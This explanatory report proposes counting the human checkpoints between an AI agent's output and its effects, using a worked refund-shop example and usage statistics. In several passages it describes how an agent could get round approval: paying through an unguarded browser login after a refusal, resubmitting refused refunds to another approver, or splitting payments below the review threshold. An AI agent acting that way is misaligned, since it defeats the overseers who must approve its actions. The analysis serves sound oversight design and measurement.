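# Counting the Human Checkpoints Between an AI System's Output and Its Real-World Effects

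## The path from an AI system's output to its effects

An AI system's output has an effect only when a person reads it and acts, or when software acts on it directly. A human checkpoint is a point between output and effect where a person must approve a particular action before it happens. The number of checkpoints roughly measures how far the system is from the effects of its output. This count appears to have no standard definition. "Human checkpoint", "effect" and "reversal window" are working terms in this report, while most of the other vocabulary comes from published sources.

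Suppose a language model produces the line "Please cancel our order for 400 chairs." In one office, a purchasing manager has asked a chatbot what to do about a late delivery, and she reads the line as advice. She can ignore it, and if she agrees, she still has to write to the supplier herself. In a second office, the line appears in a draft email, and nothing happens until someone presses send. In a third, the model has access to the company's mail account, and the software sends the message as soon as the model produces it, so the supplier may learn of the cancellation before anyone at the company does.

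The three offices have the same model and the same sentence, and differ only in the arrangement around the model. Zhu and Cai (2026) call this dimension "delegated authority" in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI systems that act. This authority ranges from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes something.

### Outputs, tool calls and effects

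An output is whatever the model produces: text, code, or a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software, a server (a program that controls a resource such as a database or a mail account) publishes a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model selects a tool and fills in the inputs. The client, the application running the model, then sends the server a short structured message. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the message contains the tool name get_weather and the location New York. The server returns a temperature of 72°F with partly cloudy skies, and the client passes this back to the model. A request to send an email would have the same form, with a different tool name and inputs.

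The model therefore never accesses the mail account directly. It emits a message, which the client can pass on at once or hold for a person to review. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that clients show people the inputs before sending them. It requires servers to validate their inputs but leaves the design of the user's side open, so two products can both comply even if one stops for approval at every call and the other never stops.

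An agent is a system that makes such calls in a loop, using the result of each to produce the next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. Zhu and Cai divide such a system into the model, the environment, the person or institution that delegates authority, and the "harness", the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory, tools, credentials and approval gates. They write, "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same distinction, with the harness setting the conditions under which a proposal changes anything. Counting the people who can stop an action therefore requires examining the harness and the organisation using it, not just the model.

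The effect is the first change outside the system that someone would care about, such as money moved, a message received or data deleted. In the chair example, it is the supplier's receipt of the email. Borderline cases take some judgement. Deleting files counts as an effect on a live server but not in a disposable copy of a computer. Looking something up usually doesn't count either, though Zhu and Cai note that a read operation can expose sensitive information to the model.

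It helps to separate the size of an effect from the number of people who could have prevented it, because a mistaken trade, once made, costs the same whether two people approved it or nobody did. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring the risk of agents, does not fully separate the two. Its impact score, from 1 to 10, is meant to measure the worst harm that a wrong output could cause. A system that only retrieves information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one with direct write access to a trading system and no human confirmation scores 10. Human oversight is also scored on its own scale, so a missing confirmation raises both scores.

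### In the loop and on the loop

*Recursive Governance* defines two common phrases as part of its oversight scale. "Human in the loop" means that a person must explicitly approve every action, while "human on the loop" means that a person can intervene, but otherwise the action runs after a set time. Further up the scale, a person reviews the day's logs, and at the top nobody reviews individual actions.

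When the person overseeing an agent is away, an action that needs their approval waits, while an agent that proceeds unless someone steps in goes ahead. Watching the second kind of agent is monitoring, and it makes sense to record it separately from checkpoints. Monitoring can still be useful, since someone who sees the first bad email go out may be able to stop the next fifty.

The phrase "in the loop" is imprecise. Zhu and Cai list the positions a person might occupy: setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring, intervening during the work, inspecting the finished product, or investigating an incident. People in these positions see different things. A manager who approves the plan "cancel late orders", for example, cannot catch an error in the order number that appears three tool calls later. If an agent does something irreversible before it asks for approval,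 Zhu and Cai call the exchange "notification rather than control".

How much that matters depends on the reversal window, the time after an action during which someone can still undo its effect. If the supplier holds cancelled stock for two days before reselling it, a phone call can recover the 400 chairs on the first day but not on the third. The closest published idea is in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. In that design, fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The reversal window also accounts for how long an action can be undone. Software actions often have a long window because a system can be restored from a saved copy of its earlier state. Zhu and Cai point out that physical actions have no general equivalent.

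### Levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and computers long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how operators control remote underwater vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. It also introduced a ten-level scale of automation that researchers have since used in other fields.

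In the version of the ten-level automation scale that textbooks usually reprint, the person does everything unaided at level one. Over the next three levels, the computer offers options, then fewer options, then a single suggestion. At level five, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level seven, the computer acts and then informs the person, and by level ten it acts without regard to the person. The difference between levels five and six is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

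A single number is a crude description of a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that automation can apply to four kinds of function, each at its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In the office with the draft email, software might find the late order, compare it with the contract and decide to cancel, all without help, while a person still has to carry out the cancellation. The checkpoint discussed here sits between selecting a decision and carrying it out.

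Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can put new coordination demands on the operator. For example, a manager who used to write cancellations and now approves drafts has to judge decisions whose reasons she did not work out herself.

### Directness of impact

The closest term for this distance in the AI literature is "directness of impact", the degree to which a system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human". *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists it as one of four characteristics that tend to increase agency, rather than defining agency as something a system either has or lacks. The other three are underspecification (the system can reach a goal without instructions on how), goal-directedness, and long-term planning.

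Their example is a literature review. A user with a search engine types queries, clicks on related works, reads papers, looks through bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and would then go through the related work on the internet without the user's intervention. The user would no longer need to say which papers were relevant, or be able to.

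The example shows human involvement in a task decreasing, but it illustrates agency in general, and several of the four characteristics increase together. It also ends with a finished document, which someone must still read and act on. In this report's terms, the more agentic system could therefore be as far from any outside effect as the search engine was. Directness of impact is a matter of degree, and Chan and colleagues give no unit for measuring it. Counting checkpoints is one way to provide a unit, but it covers only the steps between output and effect.

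Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, and autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact in their framework. Many factory robots work without an operator for long periods, but they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Under their framework, such robots are autonomous but lack agency.

### The user's role

More recent work tends to describe the user's part in the whole task. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role in each. They keep the agent, its tools and the request the same at every level. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

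| Level and user's role | What happens | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summaries and code | Full control; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | The user can take over the agent's work at any time |
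| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and consults the user on what to explore | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a login, a key or a confirmation | The user approves or refuses at those points, and can specify some of them beforehand |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the full report from the original request | The user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

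The role names can confuse readers who know an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. In that earlier scale, the "consultant" is the AI, which takes a substantive role only when a person invokes it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge of the work.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts the agents that organisations build for themselves into risk tiers, adopts these levels and attaches stricter controls to higher ones. But an agent's level may not show how many human checkpoints a path has, for at least two reasons. First, the level describes the relationship between user and agent over a whole task, which can include paths with different counts. A level 4 agent may stop for approval at a login screen and then download a dataset without stopping, which gives one path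 with a checkpoint and another with none. Second, the user may not be a human checkpoint, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, which can approve the agent's actions without any person being involved. A human checkpoint can also be someone other than the user, such as an accountant who must release a payment but never gave the agent a task.

### Steps, running time and capability

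The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to the number of human checkpoints between its output and its effects. An agent comparing prices from forty suppliers might make several hundred tool calls that only read information, then produce one draft for a person to send. Another might cancel an order with a single call, without human review. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly in the background, processing high volumes of calculations without supervision, but can use only a calculator, so hardly any of its steps affect anything outside the system.

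Running time is also a misleading guide to how many people check an AI system's output before it takes effect. An agent can work all night and leave its results for approval in the morning, while an automated payment can go through in a second. A well-known measure of AI ability adds to the confusion because it is expressed in hours. The evaluation group METR estimates an agent's "time horizon", the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. A January 2026 note from METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures task difficulty and explicitly rejects the reading that the model could be left alone for that long. Agents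 are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A time horizon measures capability, which does not determine the number of human checkpoints between a system's output and its effects. Zhu and Cai write that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, and that "A weak model can be given broad credentials." Feng and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a design decision, because a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

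Their own proposal for measuring autonomy doesn't fit well with this. In what they call an assisted evaluation, an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and testers then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its level. This measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on how capable it is, and not how much approval a company requires. An agent could pass every task alone, and so rate as level 5, in an office where two managers have to sign each order it places.

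### What the count might predict

The usefulness of the count depends partly on whether a lower count means more harm. It seems that it should, because fewer people have a chance to catch a mistake, though the damage also depends on what the agent can reach and how long its actions can be reversed. Feng and colleagues give another reason to doubt the link. They argue that an agent that can generate revenue after a simple approval from its user carries similar risks to one that can do so on its own.

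A higher count means better oversight only if the people at the checkpoints are really checking. If they aren't, an extra approval might add little except delay. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face too many prompts click approve by reflex. Zhu and Cai add that prompts can be too technical to understand, or can arrive after the decision that mattered.

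It is unclear whether the number of human checkpoints changes who is liable when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans", and they compare the people behind it to employers who are liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. But this does not settle which humans are responsible. The manager who pressed send on the cancellation, the company that gave a model its mail account and the developer who built the agent could each blame one of the others.

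## Deciding what counts as a human checkpoint and counting them

Counting checkpoints takes five steps: specifying the output and the effect, drawing every path between them, marking each point where a person acts, testing each point, and counting the ones that pass. The test and the counting rule below are working definitions, although similar tests exist in research on human oversight and in industrial safety.

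In an invented example, an online shop's agent reads complaints, decides whether the shop owes a refund, and pays it through a payment service. The agent pays refunds under $50 on its own. Larger refunds need approval from a clerk and then from a supervisor.

### Fixing the ends and drawing the paths

In the shop, the output is the agent's request to the payment service, and the effect is money reaching a customer's account. Someone else might choose a different effect, such as the customer receiving an email that promises the refund. The agent may send that email before anyone has looked at the payment, so the two effects can have different counts. It is best to report the counts separately.

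One output can also contain many actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) of agents that operate ordinary software, contrasts clicks and keystrokes with commands that compress many small steps into one. A single command could issue 300 refunds. Someone who approves it makes one decision about 300 payments, so anyone counting checkpoints should follow each payment along the path, not each tool call.

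A path is open if the agent's current credentials and settings allow the agent to use it, whether or not anyone intended that. Chen and colleagues point out that the action a model selects is not the same as the permission the system finally exercises. Suppose the shop's agent has a logged-in browser for looking up orders, and the payment service's website accepts refunds from the same login. The agent then has a second path to the customer's account that bypasses both the clerk and the supervisor. One way to find such paths is to list every credential that can move money out of the shop's account, then check which ones the agent can reach.

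On each path, we mark everyone who reads, edits, forwards or approves something. Marking too many people at this stage does no harm, because the test will remove some of them.

### The four-part test

A marked point is a human checkpoint if the person there has information about the specific action, time to judge it, and authority to refuse it, and if the action is blocked until she decides.

The clerk's information must include at least the order, the amount, the receiving account and the reason. A box with only the words "Approve refund?" would not be enough. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a review step for software built around agents, in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer its context, records the decision and resumes according to the reviewer's answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the action, the agent's reasons, what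 will change and how to undo it.

*Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), a method from INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, counts a human action as a barrier only if its response time is significantly shorter than the time the accident takes to develop. The response time includes noticing the problem, diagnosing it and acting. A watchman who makes a round every two hours may need two hours just to discover a fire, and he still has to walk to the alarm.

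Authority means that the clerk can refuse without someone overruling her by default. It is easy to confuse with information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats authority, access, tooling and time as separate requirements, since an engineer may have permission to cancel a software release but no access to the records she needs to decide whether to do so.

The block, which holds an action until a person responds, is the part that product descriptions most often obscure. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, examined AutoGen, a framework for building agents. When its human input setting is "always", an agent seeks human input after every step. But if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay, and the person is then only monitoring it. When a user does not respond before a timeout, *The Hitchhiker's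 Guide to Agentic AI* suggests asking again, proceeding with a safe default, or aborting. Asking again and aborting both keep the block in place, but a default keeps it only if the default is to leave the action undone.

Time and the block are separate requirements, and either can be present without the other. A supervisor with 24 hours to veto a payment has plenty of time but no block, because the payment still goes out if she is on holiday. A clerk who has to clear 400 refunds in half an hour has a block on every refund, but only four and a half seconds to review each one.

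The closest published work to this test is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by researchers in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. It sets four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power (she can change what happens), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can decide and follow through) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). Information corresponds to epistemic access, while authority and the block together make up most of causal power. Time affects both epistemic access and self-control.

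The checkpoint test deliberately leaves out fitting intentions. A bored clerk who approves every payment still counts as a checkpoint, because she could have stopped the payment. Her boredom is accounted for in the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that a check stops, which is measured separately. If the test included motivation, nobody could count a system's checkpoints without first interviewing its staff, and a low count could mean either few people or poorly motivated ones.

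### Would a refusal have stopped the effect?

A point can appear to pass all four parts and still make no difference, so the last question is whether this person's refusal would have prevented the effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. Jarmak's strict standard for gates on coding agents requires that a rejected action not execute through any path.

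In the shop, the clerk's refusal might not stop a refund. The agent might pay it through the browser instead, or the system might not store refusals, so that the agent submits the same refund an hour later to a colleague who doesn't know about the first attempt. In both cases the clerk does not count as a checkpoint. If the browser path is open but the agent does not switch to it after a refusal, the clerk counts on her own path, and the browser path gets a separate count of zero.

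We can use the same question to count several approvers. The shop requires both the clerk and the supervisor to approve a large refund, so either can stop it and the count is two. If approval from either one were enough, the count would be one, even if the screen listed several approvers.

INERIS accepts a check as an independent barrier if a different person does it or if it takes place in a separate sequence of work, but not if operators check themselves during a task. By that reasoning, an "Are you sure?" box that appears as soon as the clerk presses approve adds nothing to the count, but a second look the next morning, before the money goes out, could count.

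Two approvers may also rely on the same information, as when the supervisor sees only the clerk's summary. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, argued in a presentation on protection layers that an operator is not an independent layer if he relies on the same sensor as another layer or has other demands on his time. The checkpoint count is more lenient and includes both people, since each can stop the payment. The dependence between them has to be measured separately, so a count of 2 does not mean that the second person would catch what the first one missed.

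### Hard cases

A standing permission counts as zero checkpoints. When the shop's owner lets the agent pay refunds under $50, she approves a class of payments without seeing any of them, so she cannot notice if one is going to the wrong customer. Jarmak has a similar policy for her own agents. They may restart services without asking (zero checkpoints) but must get confirmation each time before they delete a branch of code (one checkpoint).

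A decision a person made earlier counts as a checkpoint if the permission leaves nothing open, as in "Refund $400 on order 1182, once". Most permissions are much looser. Zhu and Cai give the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. They recommend translating such instructions into limits that software can enforce, such as named resources, permitted operations and caps on value. These limits reduce the damage an error can do, so they belong in the record beside the count.

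An instruction to the model, such as "ask before you pay anyone", is weaker than a permission setting. Jarmak separates mechanical gates, in which software blocks an action until some condition holds, from attentional gates, in which a person has to make a decision based on evidence. An instruction in an agent's memory is neither, because nothing outside the agent enforces it. If the agent can pay without asking, the path to payment has zero human checkpoints.

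Batch approval counts as a checkpoint when the list shows each action in enough detail and the person has time to read it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends presenting, say, five file changes together instead of interrupting the user five times. Each change then has one checkpoint. This holds even if the person must accept or refuse the whole batch, because refusing is still a real option, though an unattractive one. A batch that shows only "212 refunds, total $9,460" does not count, because it gives too little information about each refund.

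Sampled review creates two paths, one with a human checkpoint and one without. If a supervisor examines one refund in twenty before payment, that refund has a count of one and the other nineteen have a count of zero. The average is 0.05, which is not the count for any single refund. Escalation also creates two paths. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run alone until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence, makes them stop and ask a person. An action that sets off no signal has a count of zero, even if it is harmful.

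A person who approves a plan counts as a checkpoint only for the actions that the plan fully specifies. As the chair example showed, someone who approves "cancel late orders" cannot catch a wrong order number. If the plan lists each order and the software refuses any call that departs from the list, the approval covers every cancellation on it. Jarmak adds that a modified action needs renewed approval. An approval can also become outdated when the action stays the same, for example if the customer's account details change after the clerk says yes. Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure in which the state of the software changes between the agent's check and its click, so the click lands on something other than what the agent had looked at.

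Automated checks do not count, even when they are stricter than people, because the count measures human mediation. A spending cap may well stop more bad payments than a tired clerk, so automated checks should be recorded in a separate column. They should also be tested for whether they can block an action. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several versions of a checking program on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In one version, the program recorded a failed check but let the database change go ahead. In another, the agent received the objection and could redraft up to twice, but the last draft went ahead even if it still failed. Only the strictest version blocked the action, though a diagram could show all three as the same "verification" box.

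A person's review counts as a checkpoint only if it happens before the effect, even if the agent has already acted. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes a pattern in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the system commits them. A programmer who reviews an agent's changes in a private copy before they reach the live product therefore counts, although the agent has already made many tool calls. An accountant who audits yesterday's refunds does not count, though she may still recover money within the reversal window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts sending email in a middle tier, where the agent proceeds, notifies the user and lets the user undo the action. This works poorly if the effect is a message received, because the user cannot make the recipient forget it.

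Whether a recipient counts as a checkpoint depends on the effect. Suppose the agent sends a supplier a request for $2,000 in compensation, which the supplier is free to ignore. For the compensation to be paid, someone at the supplier has to decide to pay it, and she counts as a checkpoint on the payment if she passes the test. She doesn't count as a checkpoint on the message itself, because she can act only after receiving it, and it might insult a business partner or reveal private information as soon as she opens it.

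A sub-agent, which is an agent that another agent starts and directs, needs its own path if it can do more than return text to its parent, for example if it has its own payment credentials. Cihon and colleagues note that one agent may talk with a person while it runs numerous sub-agents without direct human input. The person in that conversation counts as a checkpoint for a sub-agent's action only if she sees the action itself and can hold it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for coherent oversight across such chains to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. That operator is usually also best placed to draw the paths.

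### The designed count and the operated count

The shop's policy requires two checkpoints for large refunds, so the designed count is two. The operated count is the number of checkpoints active while the agent is working, and it can be lower. The clerk might have turned on a setting that automatically approves refunds for repeat customers, or the supervisor might have given the clerk her password so that refunds can go out while she is in meetings.

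Jarmak found such a gap in her own system. She had built an approval queue to reserve certain decisions for people, but her audit showed that parts of it were missing, so scripts could run without anyone's approval. The system also built commands without validating them, which weakened the link between the proposal a reviewer saw and the command that ran. In another of her systems, a check was meant to stop code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped enforcing anything when a required program was missing, which engineers call failing open. These cases come from one engineer and can't be used to estimate how often gates fail, but they show that installing a gate does not guarantee an operated count of one.

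Jarmak recommends testing a gate by running a failure experiment in a contained environment. The tester removes each component in turn, then tries approvals, refusals, edits, timeouts, expired approvals and alternative routes, checking what the system does each time. The tester also asks the reviewer what risk they believe they are checking. INERIS similarly recommends comparing the work that procedures prescribe in chemical plants with the work operators actually do. For instance, an operator under pressure may hand a task to a colleague.

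A human checkpoint also depends on the equipment around the person. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines an alarm function as the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that puts that response into effect. If the screen that should alert the shop's clerk is broken and payments go ahead without her, the operated count is zero, however good she is at her job.

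### Two summaries and a worked example

An agent usually has many paths, so a single figure for it must be a summary. The minimum count is the lowest count on any open path. The average count weights each path by how much passes along it:

average = (sum of weight × count over all paths) ÷ (sum of weights)

The weight can be traffic (the number of actions) or value (such as dollars). Suppose the shop's agent pays 1,000 refunds in a month and the browser path is closed.

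| Path | Refunds | Average refund | Total paid | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | 900 | $20 | $18,000 | 0 |
| Large refunds | 100 | $400 | $40,000 | 2 |
| All refunds | 1,000 | $58 | $58,000 | |

The minimum is 0. The average per refund is (900 × 0 + 100 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.2. The average per dollar is ($18,000 × 0 + $40,000 × 2) ÷ $58,000, or about 1.38.

The minimum of 0 is correct but severe. It doesn't reflect that 69% of the money passes two people, and it would still be 0 if the shop let the agent pay only refunds under $1 without approval. It is useful because it shows where an error or fraud could get through. If the agent splits a $400 refund into twenty payments of $20, the whole amount reaches the customer without anyone reviewing it.

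People check one refund in ten, and they check each of those twice, so the average is 0.2 checks per refund. That average could suggest that they check one refund in five, because it would be the same in a shop where one person approved 200 refunds and no one checked the other 800. It also makes a shop where someone checks every large payment look almost unsupervised.

The average of 1.38 checkpoints per dollar is misleading in the other direction. Readers could take it to mean that a typical refund passes at least one person, but 90% of refunds pass nobody, and $18,000 leaves the shop each month without a human decision. Dollar value may also be a poor guide to harm if a small payment reveals a customer's address to a stranger.

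Both averages also depend on the month being typical. If a fault made the agent issue 9,000 extra refunds of $20, the average per refund would drop to 0.02 and the average per dollar to about 0.34, even with the same approval rules. The minimum would stay at 0. The minimum is better for assessing what could go wrong, while the averages are more useful for describing how the work usually flows. Publishing the table with these figures prevents most misreadings.

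### Published alternatives

Several published measures are similar, but none counts the people on a path. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent's "efficacy" from E.0 to E.5 by combining its power over its environment with the type of environment (simulated, mediated or physical). In a mediated environment, the agent can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries.

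This scale is useful for comparing risks, but it groups together cases that the checkpoint count separates. An agent with limited power over physical objects is at E.3, and so is one with intermediate power that works only through people. The scale also uses "mediated" for both one intermediary and five. The shop's agent is hard to place when it pays small refunds, because it moves real money without going through a person or touching a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention "empowerment", a number from 0 to 1 for how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, but this does not show who could stop the agent.

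Cihon and colleagues grade human involvement on three levels: the agent always consults the user, consults them about when to stop, or never consults them. The scale is quick to apply because a rater can read the setting from the code. But as the automatic reply shows, the "always" level can include agents that do not wait for the user.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), a formal work on causation, gets closer to the counterfactual question. It defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each voter in the majority has a degree of 1.

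The formula gives different results for the shop's two approval arrangements. When both the clerk and the supervisor must agree, either refusal would have stopped the payment, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When either approval is enough and both gave it, each has a degree of 1/2. But a lone approver would also have a degree of 1, so the number of checkpoints cannot be worked out from the degree. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that in some contexts the degree should fall exponentially, as 1/2^k for k changes.

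The most developed rival is a causal-graph measure. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study how much of the effect of an AI's action passes through other decision-makers. In their main example, an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. The calculation compares three imagined worlds:

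1. The AI suggests a different treatment, E, and the calculation records how the clinician would respond.
2. The AI suggests the original treatment, C, and the calculation records what the AI would go on to do.
3. The AI suggests C and continues as in world 2, but the clinician behaves as she would have in world 1.

The difference in the chance of a given outcome between worlds 3 and 2 is the effect that runs through the clinician alone.

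If the shop's clerk would approve every refund whatever the agent proposed, the effect through her is zero, but the checkpoint count still includes her. The effect is harder to determine than the count, however. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it is generally not identifiable, meaning that two causal models can agree on the graph and all the observed data but still give different answers. Getting a single answer requires a further assumption about how chance enters the process. A shop could count its checkpoints in an afternoon from its settings and a few tests, but it could rarely estimate what its clerk would have done in situations that never occurred.

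### Why two raters may disagree

Two careful people can apply the same rules to the shop and reach different counts. One may treat the payment as the effect, while the other treats the email promising the payment as the effect. One may find the browser path that the other missed. One may also work from the policy document while the other watches a day's refunds, in which case the first reports a designed count and the second an operated count, both under the same name.

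The test also requires judgements of degree, such as how much information is enough. If the supervisor sees "$400, arrived damaged" but not the customer's photographs, one rater may pass her and another may not. The word "sufficient" is deliberately vague in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, because a university's admissions tool and a factory robot need different kinds of oversight. That is reasonable for a general theory, but it means raters have to set their own thresholds.

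The count also depends on what is treated as a single action. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. Three raters scored ten applications for them, and did not always agree even with written criteria. Tracing one effect at a time removes part of this problem, because it excludes approvals of clicks that do not contribute to that effect. It does not help when a dozen approved clicks together make up one payment and no single click shows the amount.

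Raters can reduce these differences by agreeing on the effect and the thresholds before they start, and by recording a pass or fail, with a reason, for each part of the test. Some disagreements will remain. For the supervisor without the photographs, an entry such as "1 or 2, depending on whether the summary is enough" is more useful than 2 alone.

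## Measuring the count across many deployments

Two raters can count the checkpoints in one shop in an afternoon, but nobody can do that for every agent now in use. To learn about many agents, researchers have read source code, classified usage logs, surveyed practitioners and reviewed companies' public documents. None of them set out to count human checkpoints, so the count has to be inferred from their figures.

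### Code inspection

Cihon and colleagues wanted to rate agents without running them, which is cheaper and avoids the risk that an agent does harm during the test. Their raters read the code that passes outputs between models, tools and people, and scored each application as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes. Two attributes, the available actions and the environment the agent runs in, describe its impact. The other three describe its oversight: how agents hand work to each other, how the system involves a person, and how much a user can observe.

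The raters assessed human involvement by searching for human_input_mode. This AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step ("always"), only about when to stop ("terminate"), or not at all ("never").

Seven of the ten applications scored "never", two scored "always", and one fell in between. Eight of the ten could also execute arbitrary code. Across the published scores, six applications could execute arbitrary code and scored "never", and five of those six had access to both the internet and the machine they ran on. Unless someone adds a check outside the code, the minimum count of human checkpoints for those five is zero.

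The three raters' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64. Fleiss' kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.64 means raters agree about 78% of the time. Kappa was 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, close to the overall figure, but only 0.30 for actions, or 58% agreement under the same assumption.

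The low figure for actions matters for counting checkpoints because raters who disagree about what an agent can do will draw different paths. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can write their own tools or add a second framework, so the AutoGen settings don't show everything the agent can do.

Raters can also agree on a wrong score. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent needs a person while the sub-agents that carry out the work run without one. The scoring rules put such mixtures in the middle category, but the consensus scores list Dream Team under "never" and GraphRAG under "always". A single score per application poorly describes two paths with different counts.

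At best, code inspection gives a designed count. The setting shows whether the software blocks an action, but not whether the person who must judge that action has the information, time and authority to do so. Code inspection also requires access to the code, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial products. Its main strength is scale. Most of the developers kept AutoGen's default settings (Composio, which ran code outside the protected container, was an exception), so researchers can learn something about many applications by inspecting the defaults of the one popular framework they are built on.

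### Usage logs

Logs record what agents did after deployment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API that customers use to build Anthropic's model, Claude, into their own software. The researchers had Claude classify each call using the instructions and conversation before it.

About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

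Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. It appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. The API data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show how long each user has worked with agents.

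The figures for human involvement are upper bounds. When the researchers checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes classified a call as having a human involved when there was none. A transcript can include a person's words without that person steering the agent, for instance when the agent is moderating a user's message. If Claude misclassified one in five of the calls that had no human involved, and made no mistakes in the other direction, a measured share of 73% would mean the true share, x, satisfies x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.73, which gives about 66%.

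This upper bound covers only the people who appear in the model's context. When a model requests a refund, the request goes to the customer's software, which may hold it until an accountant releases it. The model might later receive the message "refund paid", or no message at all, and the log would look the same as if the payment had gone straight through. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see such downstream review. The share of calls with a real checkpoint could therefore be lower than 73%, because some people in the transcripts had no control, or higher, because some reviewers did not appear in the transcripts.

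The 0.8% figure for irreversible calls represents about 8,000 calls in the sample. All of them could fall within the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement, or all could have had a human involved. The most useful number for a checkpoint count would be the share of irreversible calls that a person could have refused, but these two percentages aren't enough to calculate it.

The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits 200 files is 200 times as likely to appear as an agent that makes one payment, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Some calls may not have affected anything real. For example, Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its data took place.

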